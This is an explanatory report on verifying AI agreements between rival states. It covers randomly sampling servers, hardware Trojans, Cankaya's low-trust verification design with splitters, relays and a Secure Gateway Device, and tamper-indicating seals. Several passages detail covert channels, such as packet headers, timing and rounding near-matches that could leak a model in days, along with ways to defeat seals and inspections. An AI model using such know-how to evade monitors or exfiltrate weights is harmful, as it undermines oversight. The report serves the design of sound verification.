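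Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the device is a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection. They recommend designing equipment jointly, with a specification that covers its whole life, but they also found that authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction and then monitoring it takes a lot of time and work. The process would probably take longer for rivals with racks of GPUs than it did for two friendly governments with a battery-powered device that has two lights.

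### Processors too old to suspect

Moritz Kütt, Alexander Glaser and colleagues tried to make the electronics easier to trust. Their Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) ran on a commercial measurement board made by Red Pitaya. According to Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* (2021), the IBX used low-resolution gamma measurements and template matching, which compares an item's radiation pattern with one recorded from a reference item. An open platform lets both sides study the code and circuit diagrams, but a modern processor is still too complex for either side to check fully.

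Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, used the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Its features are 8 micrometres across, very large by current standards. Nobody who designed or made it then could have foreseen its use in inspecting warheads, so a backdoor meant for that purpose is very unlikely. Kouzes and Fuller made a milder suggestion in 2001, that an older and simpler processor might be preferable to a powerful one full of unnecessary features.

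A state could hide modern circuitry in a 1970s package. However, real chips from that period have so few transistors, and such large ones, that inspectors could open a sample and check the whole chip. Kütt and Glaser built a working prototype, but they note that almost thirty years of research by many groups had produced no viable and widely accepted system.

A 6502 can't replace a GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors. At ten thousand multiplications a second, a 6502 would need about four months to produce one word from a model with 100 billion parameters. It could still do small jobs in a shared verifier, such as comparing the two servers' answers and switching on one of three lights.

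### Random selection, step by step

Random selection separates the units that a party inspects from the units that go into service. Kouzes and Fuller call it perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. MacArthur and colleagues' version would work as follows if the developer supplied the servers:

1. Both parties agree on the design, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The developer supplies *N* identical servers after checking that none could leak its secrets. None of them has held any secret data.
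3. The rival picks *n* of them at random and takes them home to dismantle.
4. The rival picks one of the remaining *N* − *n* at random for use. The others go into a jointly sealed store as spares.
5. Both parties test the chosen server together, then start using it.

The developer is the last to have private access to the server that will handle its records. The rival never needs to open that server, because the developer couldn't have known which servers the rival would take home to dismantle. But the rival has to guard the chosen server from the moment of the draw, because the draw is pointless if the developer can swap the server afterwards. A later section covers the seals for this. The rival should also finish dismantling its sample before the checks begin.

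Suppose the developer has altered *k* of the servers, and the rival always recognises an altered server when it dismantles one. The chance that an altered server enters service unnoticed is

*P* = [C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)] × *k* / (*N* − *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The part in square brackets is the chance that every server in the rival's sample is clean. The rest is the chance that the server drawn for use is then an altered one. With 20 servers, of which the rival dismantles four, the results are:

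| Servers altered | Rival's sample is all clean | Server in use is then altered | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 63% | 13% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 16 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |

The developer's best chance is about 9 per cent, with four altered servers. If it alters more, the rival will probably find one.

A developer that fears exposure should alter only one server. It would then succeed one time in 20, and the rival would catch it four times in 20. In the other 15 cases, the altered server goes into the store. Cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than four times the loss from being caught. If the developer alters four servers, it is caught more than six times for each success. With one altered server, it is always caught *n* times for each success, so dismantling more servers strengthens deterrence. However,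 the chance of success stays at 1 in *N* unless the parties buy more servers.

The running example uses two servers whose answers must match, which helps the rival further. A false "compliant" passes the comparison only if both servers are altered. The developer's best chance of this falls to about 2.6 per cent, which it gets by altering six or seven of the 20 servers.

If the rival supplies the servers, as in the trusted cluster recommended in the previous section, the developer makes the draws and looks for transmitters and hidden storage. Using a second server now increases the developer's risk, because one altered server is enough to collect secrets. The rival's best chance of getting at least one altered server into service unnoticed is about 17 per cent, which it achieves by altering three. The metal room provides another defence, because the rival would still have to get the secrets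 out of it.

GPUs fail often, and each spare put into service adds to the risk of using an altered server. If one server has been altered and six spares eventually go into service after the original, the chance that the altered one is used rises from 5 to 35 per cent. The parties can counter this by dismantling another randomly chosen spare each time they need a replacement.

### When inspectors miss things

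So far the rival has recognised every altered server it opened. If it recognises each one only with probability *d*, the formula becomes

*P* = (*k* / *N*) × Σ [C(*k* − 1, *j*) × C(*N* − *k*, *n* − *j*) / C(*N* − 1, *n*)] × (1 − *d*)*ʲ*,

where the sum runs over *j*, the number of altered servers in the rival's sample. The last factor is the chance of missing all of them.

A small error rate hardly matters. If the rival spots nine in ten of the altered servers it opens, the developer's best chance of getting one into service rises only from 9.4 to 10.3 per cent. If the rival spots half, the developer does best by altering eight servers, and its chance is about 17 per cent. If the rival spots one in ten, the developer does best by altering all 20, and it escapes detection 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The random draw and the second server then give no protection, because every server is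 altered, and the rival has only its one-in-ten chance with each of the four servers it opens.

The value of *d* is therefore worth measuring. A forum post on checking chips, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, suggests adding some deliberately altered chips to the batch and keeping a sealed record of which ones they are. The number of decoys that inspectors miss would indicate how reliable their clean reports are. This tests only for the kinds of alteration that the decoy makers thought of, but it is better than guessing.

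The post also raises the possibility of a dishonest inspector. A rival that wanted to discredit the developer could claim to have found a backdoor in a chip that it had already ground to dust. The remains are hard to tie to a particular chip, because a chip normally proves its identity with a secret key, which a destroyed chip can't use. The rival could repeat the first steps that led to any suspicious finding on another server from the same batch, at the joint site, while the developer watches. That would expose an invented claim about a flaw in the whole batch, but it couldn't settle a dispute over whether a single chip had been altered.

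The method is also expensive. If a server costs $300,000, a batch of 20 costs $6 million, and the rival destroys four of them, worth $1.2 million. Kouzes and Fuller note that the parties can instead sample individual components, which is cheaper, although someone then has to assemble the chosen parts under supervision. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive when taken to extremes, and that people often invoke it without understanding how it would work in practice.

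### Photographing the boards

Inspectors can find many alterations without destroying anything. Kouzes and Fuller recommend photographing the equipment down to individual circuit boards, then comparing the pictures with the documentation and with a duplicate machine. They consider this more effective than examining the boards by eye.

Apple uses a commercial version of this practice for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones and computers. According to Apple's 2024 account, it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacture, before sealing the case. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server then receives a certificate, and a customer's device won't send data to a server without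 one.

Good pictures would probably show an extra chip, a missing part or an interposer like those in the 2025 attacks, but they wouldn't show a change inside a chip. Apple's customers also have to trust Apple, which takes the pictures and chooses the observer. In an agreement between rivals, each party would want to bring its own camera and keep its own copy of the pictures.

### Changes inside the chip

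A malicious change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware Trojan. The risk is highest during design and early manufacturing, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute. One reason, given in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), is that most companies that design chips no longer own advanced factories, so they send a digital layout to an outside manufacturer and rely on it to make exactly what they drew. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, and an industry source quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* sees little transparency about how secure these blocks are. According to the same article, making chips domestically probably would not solve the problem, because a domestic factory can have spies too.

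An AI developer that only buys GPUs would find it hard to plant a Trojan in them, but a government with influence over the chip's designer or manufacturer would find it much easier. Trojans are therefore mainly a concern for whichever party lacks influence over the chip industry.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that a chip matches its published design and confirming that the design contains no backdoor. Inspectors have to do both, but random selection helps only with the first. If the agreed design contains a backdoor, all 20 servers have it and every sample looks the same. The rival is then in the same position as a developer's victim whose *d* is close to zero.

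Even the match is very hard to check. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, according to Harack and colleagues, and inspectors have to destroy it to examine it fully. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* notes that, without a particle accelerator, high-resolution imaging typically means grinding or etching the chip away and photographing it with an electron microscope. If all the sampled chips pass inspection, that is still only statistical evidence about the chips that remain.

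Some changes might escape even this treatment. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. An attacker can alter the dopants so that a transistor stays permanently on or off, without changing the wiring. An image of the wiring will still match the design, so inspectors would need slower methods that detect the dopants themselves.

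How much this matters depends on how many chips the attacker has to modify. Harack and colleagues point out that random inspection can be a serious obstacle to an attacker who needs to modify many chips. It is much less effective against one who needs to modify only a single chip, for instance to get inside a group of chips that handles unencrypted secrets. Stealing secrets is closer to the single-chip case, while getting a false "compliant" from two matching servers is closer to the many-chip case.

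*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available checks from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. The possible attacks listed in Cankaya and colleagues' summary of the survey include malicious licensed circuitry, dopant changes and the substitution of a different piece of silicon inside the chip's package. A software update cannot repair any of these. Ilhan and colleagues propose several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do most harm. Neutral bodies would carry out verification, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

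A shared verifier would be a good candidate for the strictest level because it needs so few chips. However, Harack and colleagues expect companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and their governments, to intensely oppose any inspection that might reveal how they make their best chips. The two sides could instead design a simpler chip together and image it reliably, but it would be slower, and the slowdown would probably be greatest for AI processors and the links between them.

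Governments are working on related problems for their own use. According to Rambus, a chip technology company, the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips in August 2026, together with the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance. These documents may give negotiators a shared list of things to check, but a US standard for chips that the US government buys is unlikely to reassure China by itself.

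Clean hardware can also become untrustworthy later. The company that designed a chip normally holds the keys for signing new firmware, the low-level software that runs on it. Baker and colleagues think the parties would need a secure way to revoke these keys, as ordinary cryptographic systems already have, so that a stolen or misused key doesn't leave the chip permanently vulnerable. The parties would also need to generate the chip's own secret keys in a way the maker can't observe.

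Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. One of the two main preparations was to develop a secure, private and affordable way to check hardware. The survey by Ilhan and colleagues suggests that no such method exists yet for the most advanced chips.

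### Buying the two servers

In the running example, the parties should choose a widely sold server and let the rival buy 20 of them through several sellers, without saying what they are for. The rival already supplies the inner space and has no reason to help the developer cheat. Both parties would photograph every board at the joint site. Each would then draw four servers to dismantle at home. The developer would look for transmitters and hidden memory, and the rival would look for switches that someone in the supply chain might have added on the developer's behalf. The developer would draw two of the remaining 12 for service, and the other ten would go into the sealed store.

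At $300,000 a server, the eight dismantled machines would cost $2.4 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI cluster. The parties could use old, simple chips to build the unit that compares the answers, and inspect that unit completely. But these steps are unlikely to find a backdoor that the maker has put in every GPU of that model, so the parties also need a design that can tolerate an untrusted chip. The next section covers such designs.

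## Arranging the machine so that no single processor needs both sides' trust

Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks rivals should largely stop trying to improve inspection enough for both sides to trust the same chip. Cankaya's working paper of June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side bring processors that only it trusts. The processors do the same work, and each side monitors everything the other side's processors send. The only parts both sides have to inspect and trust are simple optical ones, which contain no logic.

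Cankaya argues against a shared chip partly because researchers in nuclear verification failed with anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. Another reason is that an agreement might need working equipment within weeks or months, while new AI hardware takes years. Even a perfect processor would need other parts that are hard to trust, such as the component that turns light from a fibre into bits, which contains its own complicated signal processor.

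Cankaya therefore applies a strict rule. A party should distrust any processor, even after inspecting it, unless its own country made and assembled it.

### Light that both sides can watch

A passive fibre splitter sends the light from one fibre down two or more others. In the simplest kind, the maker fuses the fibres' glass cores together. An inspector can check the joint under a microscope, and either party can remove a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

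If the rival's device has to send a hash out of the developer's building, a splitter on the cable can give the developer the same signal. The developer has the original data, so it can compute the hash itself and check whether the device sent anything else.

Traffic into the building needs a one-way link so the rival can send requests to its equipment without getting secrets back along the same fibre. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. Isolators are designed for particular wavelengths, so the developer also fits splitters on both sides and watches for any signal going the wrong way.

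A splitter alone won't expose every hidden message, because the developer's sensor reads only ones and zeros. The rival's laser could also carry information in the light's exact wavelength or the timing of its pulses. The developer can remove these signals with a relay that turns the light into electrical bits and resends them with its own laser at fixed times.

The rival now has to worry that the relay will change the message, so a second splitter after the relay returns a copy to the rival's device for comparison. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design that Cankaya reviewed, allows the rival's hashing device to send only a counter, a hash and a signature. Officials in the rival's capital will see a gap in the count if the relay drops a message, and the signature check will fail if the relay alters one.

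The developer can recompute the hash but not the signature, because it doesn't have the signing key. Many signature schemes use a random number, and a dishonest device could choose that number to hide a secret in the signature. The parties should therefore use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

Other parts of the system also need random numbers, and whoever chooses them could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol:

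1. Each party's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment, such as a hash of the number and some random padding.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the developer picked 1011 and the rival picked 0110, the shared number is 1101.

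The result is random if at least one party chose its number randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so the protocol doesn't delay traffic. Whoever reveals last can see the result first and refuse to continue, so the parties should record every refusal as a fault.

### Comparing answers and hiding the expected one

Each party's machine runs the whole compliance check, and the system releases no output until the answers match. Engineers already compare duplicate computers in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, although Cankaya notes that they usually do so to catch faults rather than attacks.

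Duplication works differently between rivals than in an aircraft. The developer's machine can stop a leak, because it blocks any message that doesn't match its own answer. But it doesn't protect the rival from a false "compliant" result, since a dishonest developer would rig its machine to report that, so the rival has to rely on its own machine for that protection.

Cankaya recommends at least three machines, with different hardware, software and suppliers. The developer trusts one, the rival trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. A developer that wanted a false "compliant" result would then have to get it from two machines it didn't control.

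If all the machines must agree, any one of them can block a result. A developer expecting "not compliant" could make its machine disagree and turn the answer into "fault". The third machine would help show which one had disagreed. The parties could instead accept any result that two machines agree on, but the rival and the third party could then collude to release a false "not compliant".

It is still hard to find a fast processor that even one side trusts. Cankaya addresses this by dividing each party's machine in two. A small *instructor*, built from chips the party trusts, handles the security-critical steps. An *executor*, which can be an ordinary AI server, does the heavy computation. The instructor gives the executor the model and the input, but not the output that the developer claims to have gotten from them. The executor returns its own output, and the instructor compares the two.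 Because a rigged executor can't simply copy the claimed output, it has to do the computation to produce a match.

The instructor can be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its circuits follow their specification. As a precedent, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small circuit, written in 3,543 lines of hardware code, checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing the output.

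Hiding the claimed output has limits. The developer might secretly pass it to a rigged executor in the technical details that accompany a record, so the instructor should accept only a few permitted values for each detail. The method also fails when the executor has to make a judgement, such as whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack, because a rigged executor can answer "no" without doing any work.

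### One record, from challenge to answer

In the running example, the two servers chosen by random draw would become executors, one for each party, and each party would add its own instructor. The rival's locked cabinet would hold only the rival's executor and instructor, and the developer's pair would need a separate cabinet. Suppose the rival wants to check record 48,112, which contains a customer's question and an answer that the developer says came from an approved model.

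1. The rival sends the record's number and hash through the one-way link. It might try to send secret instructions to its own equipment as well, but the developer sees every bit on its splitter. The choice of record could still carry a message, of about 20 bits if there are a million records. A joint coin flip would remove this channel, but would also prevent the rival from picking records that look suspicious.
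2. The developer supplies the record and the details needed to repeat the computation. A splitter sends the same signal to both instructors, so the developer can't show them different versions. If it has altered the record, both instructors will see that the hash doesn't match. Cankaya treats a missing or mismatched record as an outright failure by the developer.
3. Each instructor checks that the model is on the approved list, then passes the model and question to its server and keeps the claimed answer back. If an unapproved model wrote the answer, the rerun should produce something different. A rigged server on the rival's side can't hide this, because it doesn't know which answer to return.
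4. Each instructor compares the new answer with the claimed one. The developer's instructor could lie about the result, but the rival's would disagree. If both find a mismatch, the parties investigate, because a technical problem could also be the cause.
5. The rival's instructor sends its signed verdict to the developer's relay, which forwards it only if the developer's instructor agrees. If the rival's instructor tries to send stolen data, the relay blocks it. If the developer blocks an honest "not compliant", the rival gets "fault" or silence, and neither counts as a pass.
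6. The relay sends the verdict at a fixed time, and splitters give copies to both parties and to the rival's instructor. If the relay has changed the verdict, the signature fails.
7. The developer makes sure the rival's equipment has deleted the record. One method is to fill its memory with random data, then ask for random samples back. Equipment that had secretly kept the record wouldn't have room for all the random data, unless it contained hidden memory.

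For the last step, Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, while wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. Using servers without drives would therefore make the checks quicker.

### The Secure Gateway Device

These steps can't reveal an unapproved model if the developer leaves that model's work out of the records. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, makes such work harder to hide. Stock exchanges already use taps to monitor trading, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them in Frankfurt.

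In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a version for AI data centres, the Secure Gateway Device. It hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the developer must later account for any traffic the rival selects. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed through the tapped cables, but it doesn't directly prevent the work.

The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

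1. It overwrites parts of each packet's header that the sender could otherwise choose freely, using numbers from the coin-flip protocol where they must be unpredictable.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. It hashes the contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the rival, through the splitters and relay described above.

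The headers can leak data. A customer's computer can send one hidden bit per connection by choosing between two port numbers, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

To keep the tap simple, Cankaya would have it hash fixed slices of traffic without identifying the boundaries between records. The developer supplies an index that matches the slices to records, and the instructors check the index against the data.

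If the hashed text is short enough, the rival could also recover it by hashing every plausible phrase and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a phrase of fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words) within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

The gateway depends on guards ensuring that all traffic passes through it and that the data centre has no other way to communicate. It is designed for data centres that mainly serve AI answers to outside customers, and the developer must store everything the gateway hashes. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would need about €22.5 million of disks. It puts this at less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost and suggests that better data handling could greatly reduce it.

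They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. That estimate doesn't cover a version ready for use between hostile states. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with a reprogrammed network switch, but Cankaya knew of nobody who had built the function into fixed circuits.

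The wider engineering effort is also at an early stage. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of tap, Amodo listed 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and graded only four as active.

### Shared flaws and rounding errors

The developer writes the records that the rival's instructor has to read, so it can use them to attack that instructor. If both instructors run the same code, the developer can search its own copy for a flaw, practise for months, then hide the attack in a record. Separately written code and different suppliers would make this much harder. Suppose the developer has a one-in-20 chance of finding a usable flaw in any one instructor. The chance of defeating both the rival's and the third party's instructors is then one in 400 if the two are independent, but still one in 20 if they share the same code.

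The two servers in the example are the same model, so a backdoor in that model would affect both. This matters less for a rule about approved models, because the instructors check the list and compare the answers. For rules that require judgement, both servers could give the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

Using different servers creates another problem because their outputs must match exactly. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In a language model, a difference that small can occasionally change a word and everything after it.

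Cankaya would require the developer to record the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running. With this record, another type of computer can imitate the original GPU's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimised for speed.

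Cankaya also posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software could prevent an exact match. Cankaya replied that, under fixed conditions, identical results are normal when running a finished model. The reader accepted this but said training would be much harder to repeat. The objection therefore matters little in the running example, where the agreement permits only finished models.

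Accepting near-matches would avoid many disputes but would let a cheater hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods for checking near-matches leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that makes a leading model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

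Splitters can't detect a second cable or a hidden transmitter, so the arrangement still needs guarded premises. Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite and does not expect seals or chip fingerprints to be enough on their own in the near future. Security must be tightest around the checking machines, where the rival's equipment handles the developer's secrets, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But these machines might fill only three racks, which would make very tight security practical. Cankaya leaves open how to install and power them securely.

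### The case for a chip both sides can trust

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, favour new mechanisms inside AI chips that could produce reliable evidence of how a chip was used and could also block a forbidden computation before it happened. Cankaya's design examines random samples afterwards, so it can deter a violation but can't stop one. A trusted chip's protection would also be built in, which would help in places that a rival's guards can't enter, such as a military data centre in a hidden container.

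Harack and colleagues take a position between the two. They think AI work in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines the mutually verified data centre described earlier with specialised verification hardware in ordinary data centres. This would require major investment but no speculative technology.

Cankaya replies that states may not have years to wait, and that nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues still accept that transparent design and supply chains could make some components trustworthy to both sides, and they would welcome this as an extra layer of defence.

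Supporters of trusted chips can answer that Cankaya's alternative isn't quick either. Cankaya says national security agencies need years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply chain for the signal processors in fibre equipment, even for their own use. A system built in a few months would probably have to use commercial processors. Many countries also can't make their own chips, so they would have to rely on an ally's. The instructor eases this problem because it can be small and slow, so a country with only an old chip factory might be able to make one.

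Cryptography may eventually remove the need for the rival's processor to see any secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one GPU took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the 16 GPUs in the running example could prove about 1,700 records a day. If all the proofs passed, the rival could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.2 per cent of the records were false. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as long if the measured trend continued. Researchers also still need a way to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

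For now, Cankaya's arrangement suits a shared verifier better than a whole data centre. The verifier can run slowly and needs only a few machines, in a small room that the parties would guard anyway. A chip that both sides trusted would be more valuable in ordinary data centres with thousands of processors, where separate cables and guards for every group of machines would cost far more.

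## Sealing equipment so that opening it shows

The rival's inspectors will be away from the developer's metal room for most of the year, so when they return they need to know whether anyone has opened the cabinet that holds their server and instructor. They can check this with a seal that is hard to open and restore without leaving a mark. A lock isn't enough, because a skilled intruder can open it and lock it again.

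A seal shows that someone has opened the equipment but doesn't keep them out, and many seals break easily. As Johnston explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a lock delays an intruder and a burglar alarm alerts someone during the break-in, while a seal only leaves evidence for later. Its value therefore depends on how well someone inspects it afterwards.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists three parts of a sealing system: the container, the wire or other link that holds it shut, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could cut through the back of a cabinet and leave the seal on its door untouched.

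### How the main kinds work

A seal also has to be hard to copy, or an intruder could break it and fit a new one. A serial number gives little protection against this, so the better seals use random patterns.

The metal cap seal, which the IAEA has used since the 1960s, closes a loop of wire that passes through the door's fastening. The ends of the wire go into a coin-sized copper and brass case that snaps shut. Random scratches and smears of solder inside the case make each seal different. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the inside with a picture taken before installation. The hidden pattern is hard for a host to copy, but the inspector learns whether anyone tampered with the seal only after leaving the site.

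Inspectors can check fibre-optic loop seals on the spot. In the IAEA's COBRA seal, a bundle of plastic fibres replaces the wire, and closing the seal fixes the fibre ends in a random arrangement. An inspector shines light into the bundle and photographs the pattern of bright dots, then compares it with a second photograph taken at the next visit. A later version adds reflective metal particles, which set in random positions when the maker moulds the plastic body, so a forger would have to reproduce both patterns.

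Electronic seals also record when an opening happened. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light around a fibre loop about eight times a second. If the light doesn't return, the seal logs the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. According to the IAEA's handbook, there is no known way to splice the fibre between pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one loop could pass through every door and panel of a cabinet. The seal also erases its secret keys if someone opens its case (see the next section).

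The IAEA seals underwater containers with bolts that contain randomly arranged metal discs and a pin that breaks when the bolt is removed. An inspector reads both with ultrasound. The agency also uses adhesive seals, but only for jobs of 24 hours or less.

Laser surface mapping checks the container instead of the closure. A scanner builds a three-dimensional map of the cracks, pits and dents in a metal surface. If someone cuts the metal and welds it back together, a later scan won't match the first. The method would suit the welded joints of a cabinet, which no seal covers.

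### What the IAEA uses now

Inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA, and sending so many back to Vienna takes time and labour. The agency has therefore designed the Field Verifiable Passive Seal to replace the metal cap. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts, and has no battery or electronics. Inspectors check it on site with a handheld reader. The reader's software also records who attached the seal, where and when, which inspectors used to note by hand.

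An August 2025 IAEA report describes the change as gradual, so both kinds remain in use. A newer electronic model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has started to replace the EOSS and was in eight facilities in four states. Inspectors used laser mapping on spent-fuel containers in Canada in 2024. Five facilities also had a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors may not need to seal every container in it.

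Besides security, the agency's engineers had to consider cost, ease of use and acceptability to the other inspectorates that would share the seal, according to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021). For a shared AI verifier, acceptability to the host would matter most. The developer can examine a seal made only of metal and plastic and satisfy itself that the seal can't store the developer's records. An electronic seal contains a processor and memory, and perhaps a radio, so the developer would have to be as suspicious of it as of the rival's other electronics.

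### The procedure, and where each step fails

Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, use the term *use protocol* for everything people do with a seal, from buying and storing it to disposing of it and training the inspectors. In their view, a seal is no better than its protocol. For the rival's cabinet, the main steps would be:

1. *Choose the closure points.* Both parties list every place where a hand, a tool or a cable could get in, and decide what will hold each one shut. This step fails if they miss an opening, or if a hinge or panel comes off without disturbing the seal.
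2. *Record the pattern.* The rival photographs each seal's unique pattern and notes its number. A blurred or badly lit picture will make a later comparison useless. An intruder could also have tampered with the seal before it arrived, so the rival should choose its seals by random selection, as the parties did with the servers.
3. *Apply the seals with both parties present.* The rival's inspectors close each seal themselves, pull on it, and photograph it in place. If the developer's staff do this while the inspectors only watch, they could leave a seal partly open or substitute another.
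4. *Store the record in two places.* The rival keeps one copy in its embassy and another in its capital, so that a single theft or fire can't destroy the evidence. Giving the developer a copy would help it forge the seal. The rival can instead give it a hash of the pictures, which would expose any later change to them.
5. *Inspect.* At each visit, inspectors check the cabinet's walls, the wires and the seals, and compare them with the pictures. Tired or hurried inspectors miss things, and some may report a check they never made.
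6. *Remove the seals and examine them in a laboratory.* The rival replaces a few seals at each visit, chosen at random, and takes away all the pieces, since used parts can help a forger. The risk here is a dishonest inspector, who could damage a seal on the way home and blame the developer. Both parties should therefore photograph it before anyone cuts it, and open its packaging together at the joint inspection site.

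The third step is especially hard in arms control. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, note that a host may not let inspectors touch its weapons or containers, and that few if any seals account for an installer who wants to cheat. Johnston's *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) also says that few seals seem to have been designed for disarmament. The rival is in a better position than an arms inspector because it owns the cabinet and the server inside.

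The rival may still want some help from the developer's staff, since sending inspectors for every small job is expensive. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA lets a facility's operator either apply a seal or remove it, but not both. Under the same rule, the developer could reseal a panel after an urgent repair, provided that the rival's inspectors later checked and removed that seal. The inspectors would still have no proof of what happened before the developer closed the panel, so the rival should allow this only for outer panels.

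### How seals fared at Los Alamos

Most of the published evidence on how well seals work comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which the physicist Roger Johnston led from 1992. The team looked for ways to defeat seals, that is, to get past them without leaving evidence that the seal's usual inspection would detect.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (1995) covered 79 seals that need no power. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia (1996) extended the work to 94 seals, three of them electronic. They defeated every seal they studied and demonstrated 132 defeats in total. A practised person working alone took 4.3 minutes on average. The quickest defeat took three seconds and the slowest about two hours.

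By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. Johnston gives these results:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on the same kind of seal | $0.62 | $0.05 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

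The times in the last row exclude practice, which often took much longer. Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar adding only 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed. Electronic seals weren't substantially better either. They have more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory and was still presenting the 244-seal results in 2010. In his slides *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), he tells buyers that there is no best seal, because the choice depends on the adversary, the container, the staff and much else. He also says that makers, sellers and users all tend to greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

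The rival needs to know how likely its inspectors are to notice an intrusion, and these results, though they look damning, don't measure that. Johnston and Garcia point out that defeating a seal is a matter of probability, since inspectors sometimes miss a crude attack and sometimes catch a subtle one. To measure that probability, researchers would have to give inspectors a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without telling them which were which. The organisations that paid for the studies were rarely willing to fund such blind tests. When tests did take place, managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew that somebody was trying to fool them.

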